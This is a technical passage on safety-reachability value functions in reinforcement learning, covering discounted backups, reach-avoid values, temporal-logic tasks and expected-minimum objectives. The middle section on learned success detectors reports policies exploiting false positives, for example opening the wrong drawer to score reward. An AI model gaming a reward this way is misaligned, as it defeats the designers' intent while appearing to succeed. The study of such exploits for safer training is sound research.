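| Discount factor | Certain failure looks safe from | Passes that guarantee a 99% cut in error |
|---|---|---|
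| 0.9 | 7 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 4,603 |

A higher discount factor lets the values reflect later failures, but each pass corrects less of the error. Training often begins with a low $\gamma$ and raises it toward 1. The values converge to the true ones as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but at any $\gamma$ below 1 some failures can be too far in the future to turn a value negative.

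Discounting errors always make states look safer than they are. Putting the true value $V(s)$ into the discounted backup gives $(1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma V(s)$, which is at least $V(s)$ because a state's value never exceeds its margin $l(s)$. Repeating the backup never lowers the result below $V(s)$, so the discounted solution is also at least $V(s)$. The discounted safe set therefore includes all the truly safe states and possibly some unsafe ones. Hsu and colleagues note that their backup, which adds a target to reach, errs toward caution instead.

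How early the discounted value warns of a failure also depends on the size of the margins. If the margin is $m$ before the failure and $-f$ at it, the discounted value $k$ steps before the failure is $m - (m+f)\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with $m = 1$ and a shallow failure of $f = 0.1$, a doomed state looks safe if the failure is 10 or more steps away. With $m = 0.1$ and $f = 1$, it looks safe only if the failure is at least 239 steps away. Without a discount, these changes in $m$ and $f$ wouldn't affect which states count as safe.

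Discounting can also lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose one route has a margin of 1 for 100 steps and then ends in certain failure, while another has a margin of 0.2 forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first has a discounted value of about 0.27 and the second 0.2, so the agent takes the route that fails.

### The 2018 formulation

Akametalu and colleagues had proposed a different discounted backup a year before Fisac's paper. They first choose a number $L$ that is at least as high as any margin, then subtract it from every margin so that none is positive. Discounting moves a negative number up toward zero, which makes distant margins less likely to be the minimum. In terms of the original margins, their backup is

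$$Z(s) = \min\Big\{ l(s), \; (1-\gamma) L + \gamma \max_a Z(s') \Big\}$$

This backup is also a contraction with factor $\gamma$, which Akametalu and colleagues prove even with an adversarial disturbance. In the distant-failure example with $L = 1$, it gives the same value as Fisac's backup, $1 - 2\gamma^k$. The two backups always agree when the margin has only two possible values and $L$ is the higher one.

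They can differ when the margin varies more. Suppose the largest margin on the map is $L = 10$, while the margin on the doomed path is still 1. The value at the start of the path is then the smaller of 1 and $10 - 11\gamma^k$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the start looks safe when the failure is only 10 steps away, instead of 69. A wide open space elsewhere on the map therefore makes the agent more shortsighted on this path. Fisac's version avoids this by using the current state's margin instead of $L$.

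Akametalu and colleagues prove that every state with a negative $Z$ is unsafe and that, if the worst moment always comes within $K$ steps, every state with $Z$ above $L(1-\gamma^K)$ is safe. For $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 100$, that threshold is about 0.63. States with $Z$ between 0 and the threshold could be either, so they don't treat $Z = 0$ as the exact boundary of the safe set, and a cautious controller has to avoid some safe states. The guarantee also requires knowing $K$ in advance.

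The experiments confirmed that the result no longer depends on the starting values. On the grid of positions and speeds, value iteration from all zeros ended within 0.0003 of the solution it found from the usual start. Value iteration can therefore start from a coarse grid's solution to solve a finer grid faster, or from old values when more is learned about how the system moves.

### Keeping the sign exact

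Both of these backups can turn the value of a doomed state positive because they move distant margins toward a positive number. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, move them toward zero instead. For avoiding failure, with time divided into steps, this gives

$$W(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, l(s_t), \qquad W(s) = \min\Big\{ l(s), \; \gamma \max_a W(s') \Big\}$$

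Multiplying a margin by $\gamma^t$ never changes its sign, so $W$ is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. The distant failure has value $-\gamma^k$, which is negative for every $k$.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their continuous-time version is a contraction and that its only solution is also the solution of the matching Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They give the proofs for reaching a target and explain that those for avoiding failure are analogous. The proofs require that the system's laws of motion not change over time and that small changes in the state have limited effects on both its motion and its margin. The margin must also be bounded and have the correct sign everywhere. Designers can ensure this when the margin is a measured distance, but it isn't guaranteed when the margin is a learned reward.

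The sign is exact, but the values lose other information. On an infinite horizon, every safe state has a value of 0, because discounting shrinks even a large positive margin toward zero as $t$ grows, and the minimum picks out that limit. For the parked robot, $W = \min\{1, \gamma W\}$ has only the solution $W = 0$. The values therefore give the agent no reason to prefer a wide corridor to a narrow one. Akametalu and colleagues had rejected this formula for the related reason that discounting a positive margin makes it more likely to be the minimum rather than less.

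Distant failures are also hard to distinguish from safety. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure 459 steps away has a value of about −0.01, and one 1,000 steps away has about −0.00004. An estimation error of 0.01 could hide either one.

Errors of that size are normal for a neural network, and the contraction proof doesn't cover training one. Each round of training computes new target values with the backup and then adjusts the network to fit them. The backup brings estimates closer to the correct values, but the fitting step can move them further away. For example, suppose a network with one adjustable weight $w$ assigns value $w$ to state A and $2w$ to state B. Both states have margin 1, A leads to B, and B leads to itself. The correct values are 0, which the network can represent with $w = 0$. If $w$ is negative and $\gamma = 0.99$, the backup sets both targets to $1.98w$, and the least-squares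 fit changes the weight to $1.188w$. Each round therefore makes the error about 19% larger. Starting from −0.1, the weight reaches about −3 after 20 rounds, and the network rates both states as badly unsafe even though they are safe.

El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the method converges with neural networks. In their tests, the learned values closely matched numerical solutions for a two-dimensional system and for a simple three-dimensional model of a car that must steer around an obstacle. Grid-based methods can already solve problems of this size, so the tests don't show that the method works on problems too large for them.

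### Looking further ahead

One-step backups are also slow, because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random number of steps $n$. The chance that $n$ equals $k$ is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, so the average is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps at $\lambda = 0.99$. The update takes the minimum margin over those $n$ steps and, with probability $\delta^n$, also includes in that minimum the current value estimate for the state that follows them.

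Chen and colleagues prove that this is a contraction for any $\lambda$ and $\delta$ below 1. The factor is the average of $\delta^n$, which works out to

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

When both parameters are 0.99, the factor is about 0.50, so each full update roughly halves the bound on the error instead of cutting it by 1%. At $\lambda = 0$, every update uses a single step and the equation becomes Fisac's with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$.

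The solution equals the true value only in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For smaller $\lambda$, it is biased toward classifying states as safe, as Fisac's is. In the distant-failure example with both parameters at 0.99, the value is $1 - 2(1 + 0.01k)\,0.99^k$. This turns positive at 167 steps, so the method detects failures more than twice as far ahead as the ordinary discount does, but still misses later ones.

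| Backup, with parameters at 0.99 | Value $k$ steps before failure | Failure looks safe from | Contraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | −1 | Never | None |
| Fisac and colleagues | $1 - 2\gamma^k$ | 69 steps | 0.99 |
| Akametalu and colleagues, $L = 10$ | $\min\{1,\, 10 - 11\gamma^k\}$ | 10 steps | 0.99 |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | $-\gamma^k$ | Never | 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | $1 - 2(1+0.01k)\,0.99^k$ | 167 steps | 0.50 |

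The proofs for λ-reachability apply to a fixed policy. They show how to calculate that policy's safety but not how to find the safest policy, so a state that the method marks as doomed might be safe under a better policy. The proofs also assume recordings of unlimited length. Real recordings are finite, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off the random horizon can bias the values.

Their experiments used neural networks to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or be hit by an obstacle. In simulation on flat ground, the network trained with λ-reachability misclassified as safe 0.2% of the states that led to a failure, compared with 49% for Fisac's method and 47% for the version with $\lambda = 0$. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result at $\lambda = 0$ to the slow spread of information in one-step updates, although a limited horizon could also contribute. On recordings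 from a real robot on flat ground, the error rates were 20% for λ-reachability and 45% for Fisac's method. A shorter average horizon of two steps did slightly better, at 19%, possibly because noisy sensors made the distant future harder to predict.

### Safety and task reward in one value

The backups so far contain no reward for getting a task done. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two by using a safety value to cap the task return. Leaving out the disturbance that they also include, their equation is

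$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, l(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big], \; Y(s,a) \Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $Y$ is the current policy's safety value, which the system learns with Fisac's backup. Once the task return exceeds $Y$, further reward does not increase that part of $Q$.

The cap would also limit the gain from an inflated reward. If $l(s)$ and $Y(s,a)$ are both 2, then $Q(s,a)$ can't exceed 2 even if an error adds 100 to the reward. However, the protection depends on how designers scale the margins relative to the rewards, and it is weakest where the safety value is high. An exploit that does no physical damage could therefore still have a high Q-value. Rao and colleagues don't test the method on faulty rewards.

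One proof shows that the safety backup is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and another shows that the combined backup is a contraction when the safety values are fixed. During training, the policy and the safety values change together. A small change in $Q$ can make a different action look best, and the new policy may have very different safety values, so the two proofs don't establish that the combined process is a contraction.

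Rao and colleagues instead prove convergence for a scheme that updates the safety values much faster than the combined values. Late in training, the safety values nearly catch up with the current policy before it changes much. The proof covers values stored in tables, with finitely many states and actions. It requires unbiased target estimates and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, with the ratio of slow to fast step sizes going to zero. It shows convergence to a set of solutions rather than a single one.

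The safety values identify the policy's true safe set only as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a state can still be classified as safe when failure is certain 69 steps later. Rao and colleagues report stable training and almost no safety violations when using neural networks in simulated control tasks, but their convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks.

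## Adding a goal to the worst-case value

A robot that never moves can have an excellent safety value. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can usually stay safe by remaining at rest, and that it could reach its goal more easily by ignoring the safety constraints. They therefore use a value that is high only if the robot reaches its goal without violating those constraints on the way.

### Reach, avoid and reach-avoid values

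The definition needs two scores for each state. The target score $r(s)$ is positive inside the target region and negative outside it. The safety score $q(s)$ is the margin function, which the previous section wrote as $l(s)$. Maximizing over all sequences of actions gives three values:

$$V_{\text{reach}}(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \max_{t \ge 0} \; r(s_t)$$

$$V_{\text{avoid}}(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; q(s_t)$$

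$$V(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \max_{t \ge 0} \; \min\Big\{ r(s_t), \; \min_{\tau \le t} q(s_\tau) \Big\}$$

The third is the reach-avoid value. For each possible arrival time $t$, it takes the smaller of the target score at that moment and the lowest safety score up to then. It is positive exactly when the agent can reach the target without failing first.

To find the backup, compare the agent's two options in state $s$. Finishing now scores $\min\{r(s), q(s)\}$, and continuing scores at most $\min\{q(s), \max_a V(s')\}$. The better of the two is

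$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ q(s), \; \max\big\{ r(s), \; \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

Suppose a robot has to get to a shelf. It can wait at the start, take a narrow aisle, or drive through a spill, which counts as a failure.

| State | Possible next states | $r$ | $q$ | Reach | Avoid | Reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start, aisle, spill | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Aisle | Shelf | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
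| Spill | Shelf | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shelf | Shelf | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Value iteration begins with the score for finishing immediately, which is 1 at the shelf and −1 everywhere else. On the first pass, the aisle's value rises to min{0.5, max{−1, 1}} = 0.5, while the spill stays at −1 because of its safety score. On the second pass, the start's value rises to min{2, max{−1, 0.5}} = 0.5, and a third pass changes nothing.

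The avoid value is highest for waiting at the start, because taking the aisle would lower the minimum from 2 to 0.5. The reach value is the same for the aisle and the spill. Only the reach-avoid value is higher for the aisle than for both alternatives.

Taking the smaller of separately calculated reach and avoid values doesn't reliably give the reach-avoid value. If someone closed the aisle, the start would still have a reach value of 1, because the agent could drive through the spill, and an avoid value of 2, because it could wait. But no single plan achieves both values, so the reach-avoid value would be −1. Hsu and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an agent can't stay safe forever but can reach the target before it fails.

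### Discounting and delay

Like the undiscounted safety backup, this equation has false solutions, but here they can be too high. Waiting keeps the robot at the start, so an initial guess of 2 gives min{2, max{−1, 2}} = 2 on every pass, and the robot appears to succeed by waiting.

Hsu and colleagues fix this with a discounted backup:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s), q(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ q(s), \; \max\big\{ r(s), \; \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

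The earlier contraction proof still applies, because taking the maximum with the same $r(s)$ can't move two estimates further apart. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the aisle's value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the start's value is about 0.22.

Discounting lowers these values, whereas it raised the safety values. Suppose the target score is −1 until the agent arrives and 1 at the target, with ample safety margins throughout. The value for a target $k$ steps away is then $2\gamma^k - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative from 69 steps onward, so the agent may treat a reachable target as out of reach. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted method never marks an impossible task as possible if the scores are correct and the solution is exact. Neural networks only approximate the solution, and their network for a simulated lunar lander had a false-success rate of 20%.

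Even a correct undiscounted value doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal. After waiting one step, the robot can still take the aisle, so waiting and leaving both have a value of 0.5. A policy that picks either of two equally good actions could wait forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this problem with a two-state example. The paper adds a timer and uses the shortest deadline that still allows the highest score, so the agent can't keep postponing the task.

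Discounting also breaks the tie in the warehouse. At $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting one step lowers the starting state's value from about 0.22 to 0.09. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is only about 0.015, which a neural network's errors could easily hide.

### False positives in the target score

A goal gives the agent a reason to act, but it also creates a new way for errors in a learned reward to mislead the agent. Suppose the learned target score for the start is 0.9 instead of −1, perhaps because a camera-based model mistakes a nearby shelf for the right one. The start's value becomes min{2, max{0.9, 0.5}} = 0.9. The best policy is to stay there, so the robot again does nothing, but its value now indicates success.

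The reach part of the value is a maximum, so a single overrated state is enough to inflate it. Suppose each state outside the target has an independent 0.1% chance of being a false positive. If the agent can safely reach 1,000 such states, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a false positive. With 10,000 states, the chance is over 99.99%. By contrast, a trajectory with five failed states has a high minimum only if the learned safety score overrates all five.

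Random noise has a similar effect. On average, it lowers the minimum of many scores and raises the maximum by the same amount. If 100 reachable states all have a correct target score of −0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest learned score is about 0.05 on average. An agent that searches for the maximum will tend to find a state whose learned score is too high.

The reach-avoid value limits how much an agent can gain from an error in the target score. Visiting a false target twice adds nothing, and the safety scores along the way cap the gain. If the false score at the start were 100 instead of 0.9, the value there would still be at most 2. But a small error can be as harmful as a large one if it makes the target score positive.

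An agent may also prefer a false target to a real one because the false one is closer. With scores of −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a false target five steps away has a value of 0.90, while a real target 50 steps away has a value of 0.21.

If no learned score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the undiscounted reach-avoid value is also off by at most $\varepsilon$. Developers could subtract $\varepsilon$ from both scores, and any value that remained positive would then correctly indicate success. As with the earlier error bounds, this works only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in every state the agent can reach.

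### Evidence from learned success detectors

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can exploit a success classifier by reaching states unlike the classifier's training examples. Ruling this out would require negative examples covering the whole state space, so the researchers instead asked users to label a modest number of states during training. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) looked for errors before deployment by generating behavior with high predicted reward and asking people to judge it. This greatly reduced false positives in a two-dimensional navigation task, where covering the state space is much easier than it is with a robot's camera images.

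Newer detectors use vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a policy for a simulated nut-assembly task using only such a model's success judgments. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model sometimes reported success when the arm had only picked up the object.

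The researchers then used a few demonstrations to search for a better instruction for the model. They scored each instruction by the share of unfinished attempts the model correctly rejected, plus 0.01 times the share of successes it recognized. This weighting suits a reach value because the agent needs only one recognized success, while a single false positive can lead it away from the task. However, an instruction that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeated the search from different starting points.

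Stricter detectors can give too little guidance. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini with a reward model designed for robots. Policies trained with the general-purpose models mostly failed by exploiting false positives. When policies trained with the specialized model failed, it was more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

False positives can also increase while the policy improves at the real task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by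 1.6.

Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This works much like a target score, since crossing the threshold once is enough. In tests on the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes crossed the threshold. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

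These experiments show that policies find false positives in learned success detectors. None of them trained a reach-avoid value on a faulty target score, so the effect on a reach-avoid agent is deduced from the formula.

A safety score could block the wrong-drawer exploit if it became negative whenever another drawer opened. The agent's value would then be negative however high the target score was. Luo and colleagues used a related fix, redrawing the images before scoring an attempt so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its original position. Success then rose by 14.1 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 1.9 points. Both fixes require knowing which objects the robot should leave alone.

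### Staying safe and reaching several targets

The reach-avoid value does not depend on what happens after the goal is reached. In the previous section, a car traveling at 10 meters per second was 8 meters from a wall and needed 10 meters to stop. If the goal is a parking bay and the car is already inside it, the reach-avoid task is complete even though the car is about to crash.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, instead use the lowest safety score on the whole trajectory:

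$$\min\Big\{ \max_t r(s_t), \; \min_t q(s_t) \Big\}$$

Two familiar calculations provably solve this problem. The first finds the avoid value, and the second finds an ordinary reach-avoid value with the target score $\min\{r(s), V_{\text{avoid}}(s)\}$. For the car, a target score of 1 becomes −2, so it has to enter the bay more slowly. Taking the minimum doesn't remove false targets. The warehouse robot can stay safely at the start forever, so a false target score of 0.9 there is unchanged.

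The same paper covers tasks with two targets, which the agent can reach in either order. Reaching the first target helps only if the agent can still get to the second, so the combined target score is

$$r_{\text{both}}(s) = \max\Big\{ \min\{r_1(s), V_2(s)\}, \; \min\{r_2(s), V_1(s)\} \Big\}$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the reach values for each target alone. The agent also needs some memory. Suppose it starts between two targets and has to return through the middle to get from one to the other. A deterministic policy that depends only on its position always turns the same way in the middle, so it reaches only one target. Sharpless and colleagues add the best score so far for each target to the state, and they prove that no further history would help.

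This formula is unsuitable for checking a single goal with two detectors, because the agent can satisfy each detector at a different time. Suppose one false target scores 0.9 on the first detector and −0.5 on the second, and another has the reverse scores. An agent that visits both gets a value of 0.9. Using $\min\{r_1(s), r_2(s)\}$ as a single target score would give −0.5, because a false target would score high only if both detectors were wrong about the same state.

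### Tasks written in temporal logic

Temporal logic expresses longer instructions with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", which correspond to the reach, avoid and reach-avoid values. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So et al., 2026) breaks a broad class of these instructions into a network of simpler values. When several targets must be visited in a fixed order, for example, the calculation starts with the last target and works backward, and each target's score includes the value of completing the remaining steps. When $N$ targets can be visited in any order, the number of values grows roughly as $2^N$, so ten targets require about 1,000.

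Some tasks, such as repeatedly delivering packages, have no final step. The value of such a task depends on itself, because completing one delivery counts only if the robot can go on to make more. Sharpless and colleagues introduce another discounted backup for these tasks and prove that it is a contraction.

The logic makes the order and safety requirements explicit, but the scores can still encourage unintended behavior. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches its target and then moves far away to increase its safety margin. They mostly avoid this by using only two scores, one for satisfying a condition and one for violating it. This removes the incentive for extra margin, but also the information about how close the agent is to failure.

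Breaking a task into parts can also fail when an opponent controls a disturbance. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that the breakdown still works if postponing the second part never makes the whole task easier. For a sequence of targets, it is enough that the safety rules don't become stricter after the first target.

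*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with a deadline. The agent succeeds if it reaches a target in time or is in an approved set of states at the deadline, provided it stays safe until then. If the approved set includes every safe state, waiting safely counts as success. This is useful when the agent is allowed to decline the task, but it brings back the original problem when someone needs the task done.

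### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

The reach-avoid value also leaves out ordinary drawbacks such as energy use. Treating every drawback as a low safety score would discourage useful work, as in the earlier three-state example, where the agent had no reason under the minimum to accept a penalty of 1 for a large later gain.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) handles costs with a budget. It adds to the state a flag that records any failure and the budget that remains. Each action subtracts its cost from the budget, and the agent succeeds only if it reaches the target with no failure and a budget of at least zero. The smallest starting budget that allows success is the lowest possible cost. For example, if the lowest cost of any safe route is 5, the agent fails with a budget of 4 and succeeds with a budget of 5.

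When the target score is learned, minimizing cost can make a false target more attractive. For example, if the agent can reach a false target at a cost of 1, the smallest successful budget falls from 5 to 1, and the agent goes to the false target. Ge and Fan also note that two policies that miss the target can have the same value even if only one is unsafe. Their theory assumes that each action has one definite result.

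*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for random outcomes by requiring a minimum probability of success and then reducing the expected cost. Its discounted value gives a lower bound on that probability, but the bound weakens as the number of steps to the target grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent certain to reach the target safely in exactly 100 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of success by the bound. The paper corrects for this with an estimated adjustment, which improves the training signal but isn't a guaranteed bound.

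## Expected minimums when outcomes are random

Most of the backups so far assume that each action leads to one definite next state. In their survey of reachability methods, Ganai and colleagues list seven main approaches that learn without a model, five of which handle only deterministic systems. But real robots slip and language models sample their words, so the same policy can produce a different lowest score on each run. The natural objective is then to maximize the average of these lowest scores, called the expected minimum. It is harder to calculate than an expected sum because taking the average before the minimum can give a different result from taking it after.

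### Averaging too early

Suppose the current score is 0.5 and the final score, one step later, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The minimum is 0 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half, so the expected minimum is 0.25. Averaging the final score before taking the minimum gives min{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5, twice the correct value.

In general, for a present score $c$ and a random later minimum $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{c, X\}\big] \;\le\; \min\big\{c, \; \mathbb{E}[X]\big\}$$

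The smaller of $c$ and $X$ never exceeds either one, so its average can't exceed $c$ or the average of $X$. Averaging $X$ before taking the minimum therefore makes the future look at least as good as it is, and usually better if $X$ can fall on either side of $c$. Sums don't have this problem, because $c + \mathbb{E}[X]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[c + X]$.

For a maximum, the error is in the opposite direction: averaging the outcomes first can underestimate the expected maximum. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which the agent receives 6 and then chooses between two options. The first pays 12 or 0 and the second pays 9 or 7, each at even odds. The expected maximum is 9 for the first option and 8 for the second. Averaging first gives 6 and 8, so the agent wrongly chooses the second.

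Averaging over outcomes before taking the minimum lets good outcomes make up for bad ones, which the minimum is meant to prevent. Suppose a robot with a margin of 0.5 can take an action that ends the run at a margin of 2 or −1, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so the action looks safe, although it fails half the time and its expected minimum is −0.25. A faulty learned margin can make this error much worse. If the good outcome has a learned margin of 100, the action could fail 90% of the time and still have an average next margin of 9.1. The minimum of that average and the present margin is still 0.5. Taking the minimum first would count the 100 as 0.5 and give an expected minimum of −0.85.

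### What the learner converges to

Rao and colleagues use a safety backup that takes the minimum of the present margin and the average next value, the order that gives 0.5 in the first example. Ordinary Q-learning instead samples one next state at a time, takes the minimum, and averages the resulting targets over many updates. In the first example the targets are 0 and 0.5, so it learns the correct value of 0.25.

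This works only when the random outcome is one step away. Suppose the score is 0.5 now, is certain to be 1 at the next step, and is either 0 or 1 at the end. The middle state's value is already an average, 0.5, so every target for the first state is min{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5, although the expected minimum is still 0.25.

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, study this type of learning in general. They replace the plus sign in the Bellman update with another operation $g$:

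$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow g\big(r, \; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Cui and Yu prove that, with $\gamma$ below 1, the values converge to the same answer from any starting point if $|g(a,b) - g(a,c)| \le |b-c|$ for all numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The minimum meets this condition. But when rewards or transitions are random, the values may converge to something other than the expected minimum, and the policy they favor may not be the best one. Cui and Yu prove that the policy is optimal only when rewards and transitions are deterministic and $g$ never falls as the later value rises.

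Those assumptions suit problems such as routing data through a network with fixed link speeds, where the slowest link limits the whole route. The method adds nothing to the state but, like that of El-Hajj and colleagues, it discounts later scores toward zero, which makes distant positive scores more likely to be the minimum.

Rao and colleagues' guarantees also apply to fewer cases when outcomes are random. Their convergence proof requires the average sampled target to equal the backup. In the first example, single samples average 0.25 while the backup gives 0.5, so the requirement isn't met, although the sampled targets happen to be closer to the truth. Meeting it generally requires a model that can average over next states before taking the minimum. Their safety proof assumes that, wherever a safe action exists, any action that risks leaving the safe region has a negative safety value.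 The robot's even gamble between 2 and −1 has a safety value of 0.5, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Chen and colleagues' multi-step updates reduce the error from averaging too early. When the updates use whole trajectories, the average of many recorded minimums estimates the expected minimum for the policy that produced them. This estimate is noisy because each long trajectory provides only one sample of what could have happened.

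Designers can also avoid averages by assuming that chance always produces the worst possible outcome. The value in the first example is then 0. This assumption is often too cautious, because a very unlikely disaster counts as much as a certain one.

### Adding the lowest score to the state

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, turn the expected minimum back into an ordinary expected sum. They add the lowest score so far, $h$, to the state. The first step earns its own score, and each later step earns

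$$\min\{0, \; r_t - h_t\}, \qquad h_{t+1} = \min\{h_t, r_t\}$$

The first reward is the first step's score, and each later reward is the change in the minimum score so far. A solution with step scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.8, −0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to its minimum of 0.7. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected return equals the expected minimum for every policy, so standard algorithms and their convergence proofs apply even when outcomes are random.

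The policy needs $h$ as an input because the best action can depend on it. In the paper's two-step example, the first score is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed score of 0 and a gamble that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise.

| Second choice | Expected minimum after 1 | Expected minimum after −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the certain 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
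| Always the gamble | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| The gamble only after 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 |

After a first score of −1, the certain 0 can't lower the minimum, but the gamble might. After a first score of 1, the certain 0 will lower the minimum, while the gamble usually won't. An agent that can't remember the first score has to treat both cases alike.

Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's update always chooses the certain 0 here, for an overall score of −0.5. That result depends on giving the end of the run a value of 0, which caps the gamble's good outcome at 0. Without the cap, the update would always choose the gamble and score −0.2, which is still worse than −0.15.

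The method requires runs that end. It adds only one number, $h$, to the state, but if $h$ can take 100 values, a table of values could need 100 times as many entries. Many of the new rewards are zero, which can slow learning. Nägele and colleagues saw slow early learning with a related maximum objective when runs lasted many hundreds of steps. But in a simulated lunar lander with random wind, penalizing the highest speed in this way gave a better trade-off between speed and task reward than penalizing the sum of squared speeds.

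Veviurko and colleagues track a similar extra number for the discounted maximum. After each step, they take the larger of the stored number and the new reward, then divide by $\gamma$. The division keeps an old reward at full weight while later rewards shrink. They prove that the resulting backup is a contraction and derive policy gradients for it, without assuming deterministic outcomes. In a maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, their method learned to reach the goal, while a version that averaged too early was highly inconsistent.

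Their theory requires rewards that are bounded and never negative. To use it for a minimum, a designer could subtract each score from the highest possible score, so that the largest result marks the worst moment. However, the stored number can become large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 becomes about 152 after 500 steps, and a neural network has to represent that whole range.

Remembering the lowest score also exposes a weakness of the objective. Once a run contains a score of −1, only a score below −1 can lower its minimum, so the agent has no reason to avoid a later step that scores −0.9. If the −1 was a scoring error, that one error removes the incentive to behave well for the rest of the run.

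### Distributions and failure probabilities

Another fix is to delay the averaging. In the version of their method for random outcomes, Tang and colleagues pass back the whole distribution of the later result instead of its average. In the first example, the later minimum is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Capping both outcomes at 0.5 leaves 0 or 0.5, and averaging at the end gives 0.25.

This doesn't require a larger state, but the learner has to represent a distribution for every state. For deterministic problems, Tang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if each update shrinks the difference between any two later values by a fixed factor, which is true of the discounted minimum but not the undiscounted one. They leave the conflict between average minimums and minimums of averages under random outcomes to future work. Finding the best policy is also harder than evaluating a given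 one, because a policy without memory still can't distinguish the two cases in the table.

When it only matters whether a run ever fails, a single probability is enough. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. Their equation is equivalent to the following one for the probability $P(s)$ of staying safe:

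$$P(s) = \min\big\{ c(s), \; \mathbb{E}[P(s')] \big\}$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it isn't, so averaging inside the minimum still gives the correct expected minimum. In an unsafe state, the minimum is 0 whatever comes next. In a safe state, the cap of 1 has no effect because the average is a probability, which can't exceed 1.

Such probabilities also give the expected minimum if the learner estimates them for many thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, with $M$ as the lowest score in a run,

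$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^1 \Pr(M > x)\, dx$$

In the first example, the probability is one half for every threshold below 0.5 and zero above it, so the integral is 0.25. Ten evenly spaced thresholds would give the expected minimum of any policy to within 0.1.

A failure probability can reveal risks that are not apparent from the expected minimum. Suppose one action leads to a minimum of 1 in 95% of runs and −1 in the rest, while another always leads to 0.5. The first has the higher expected minimum, 0.9, but fails in 5% of runs.

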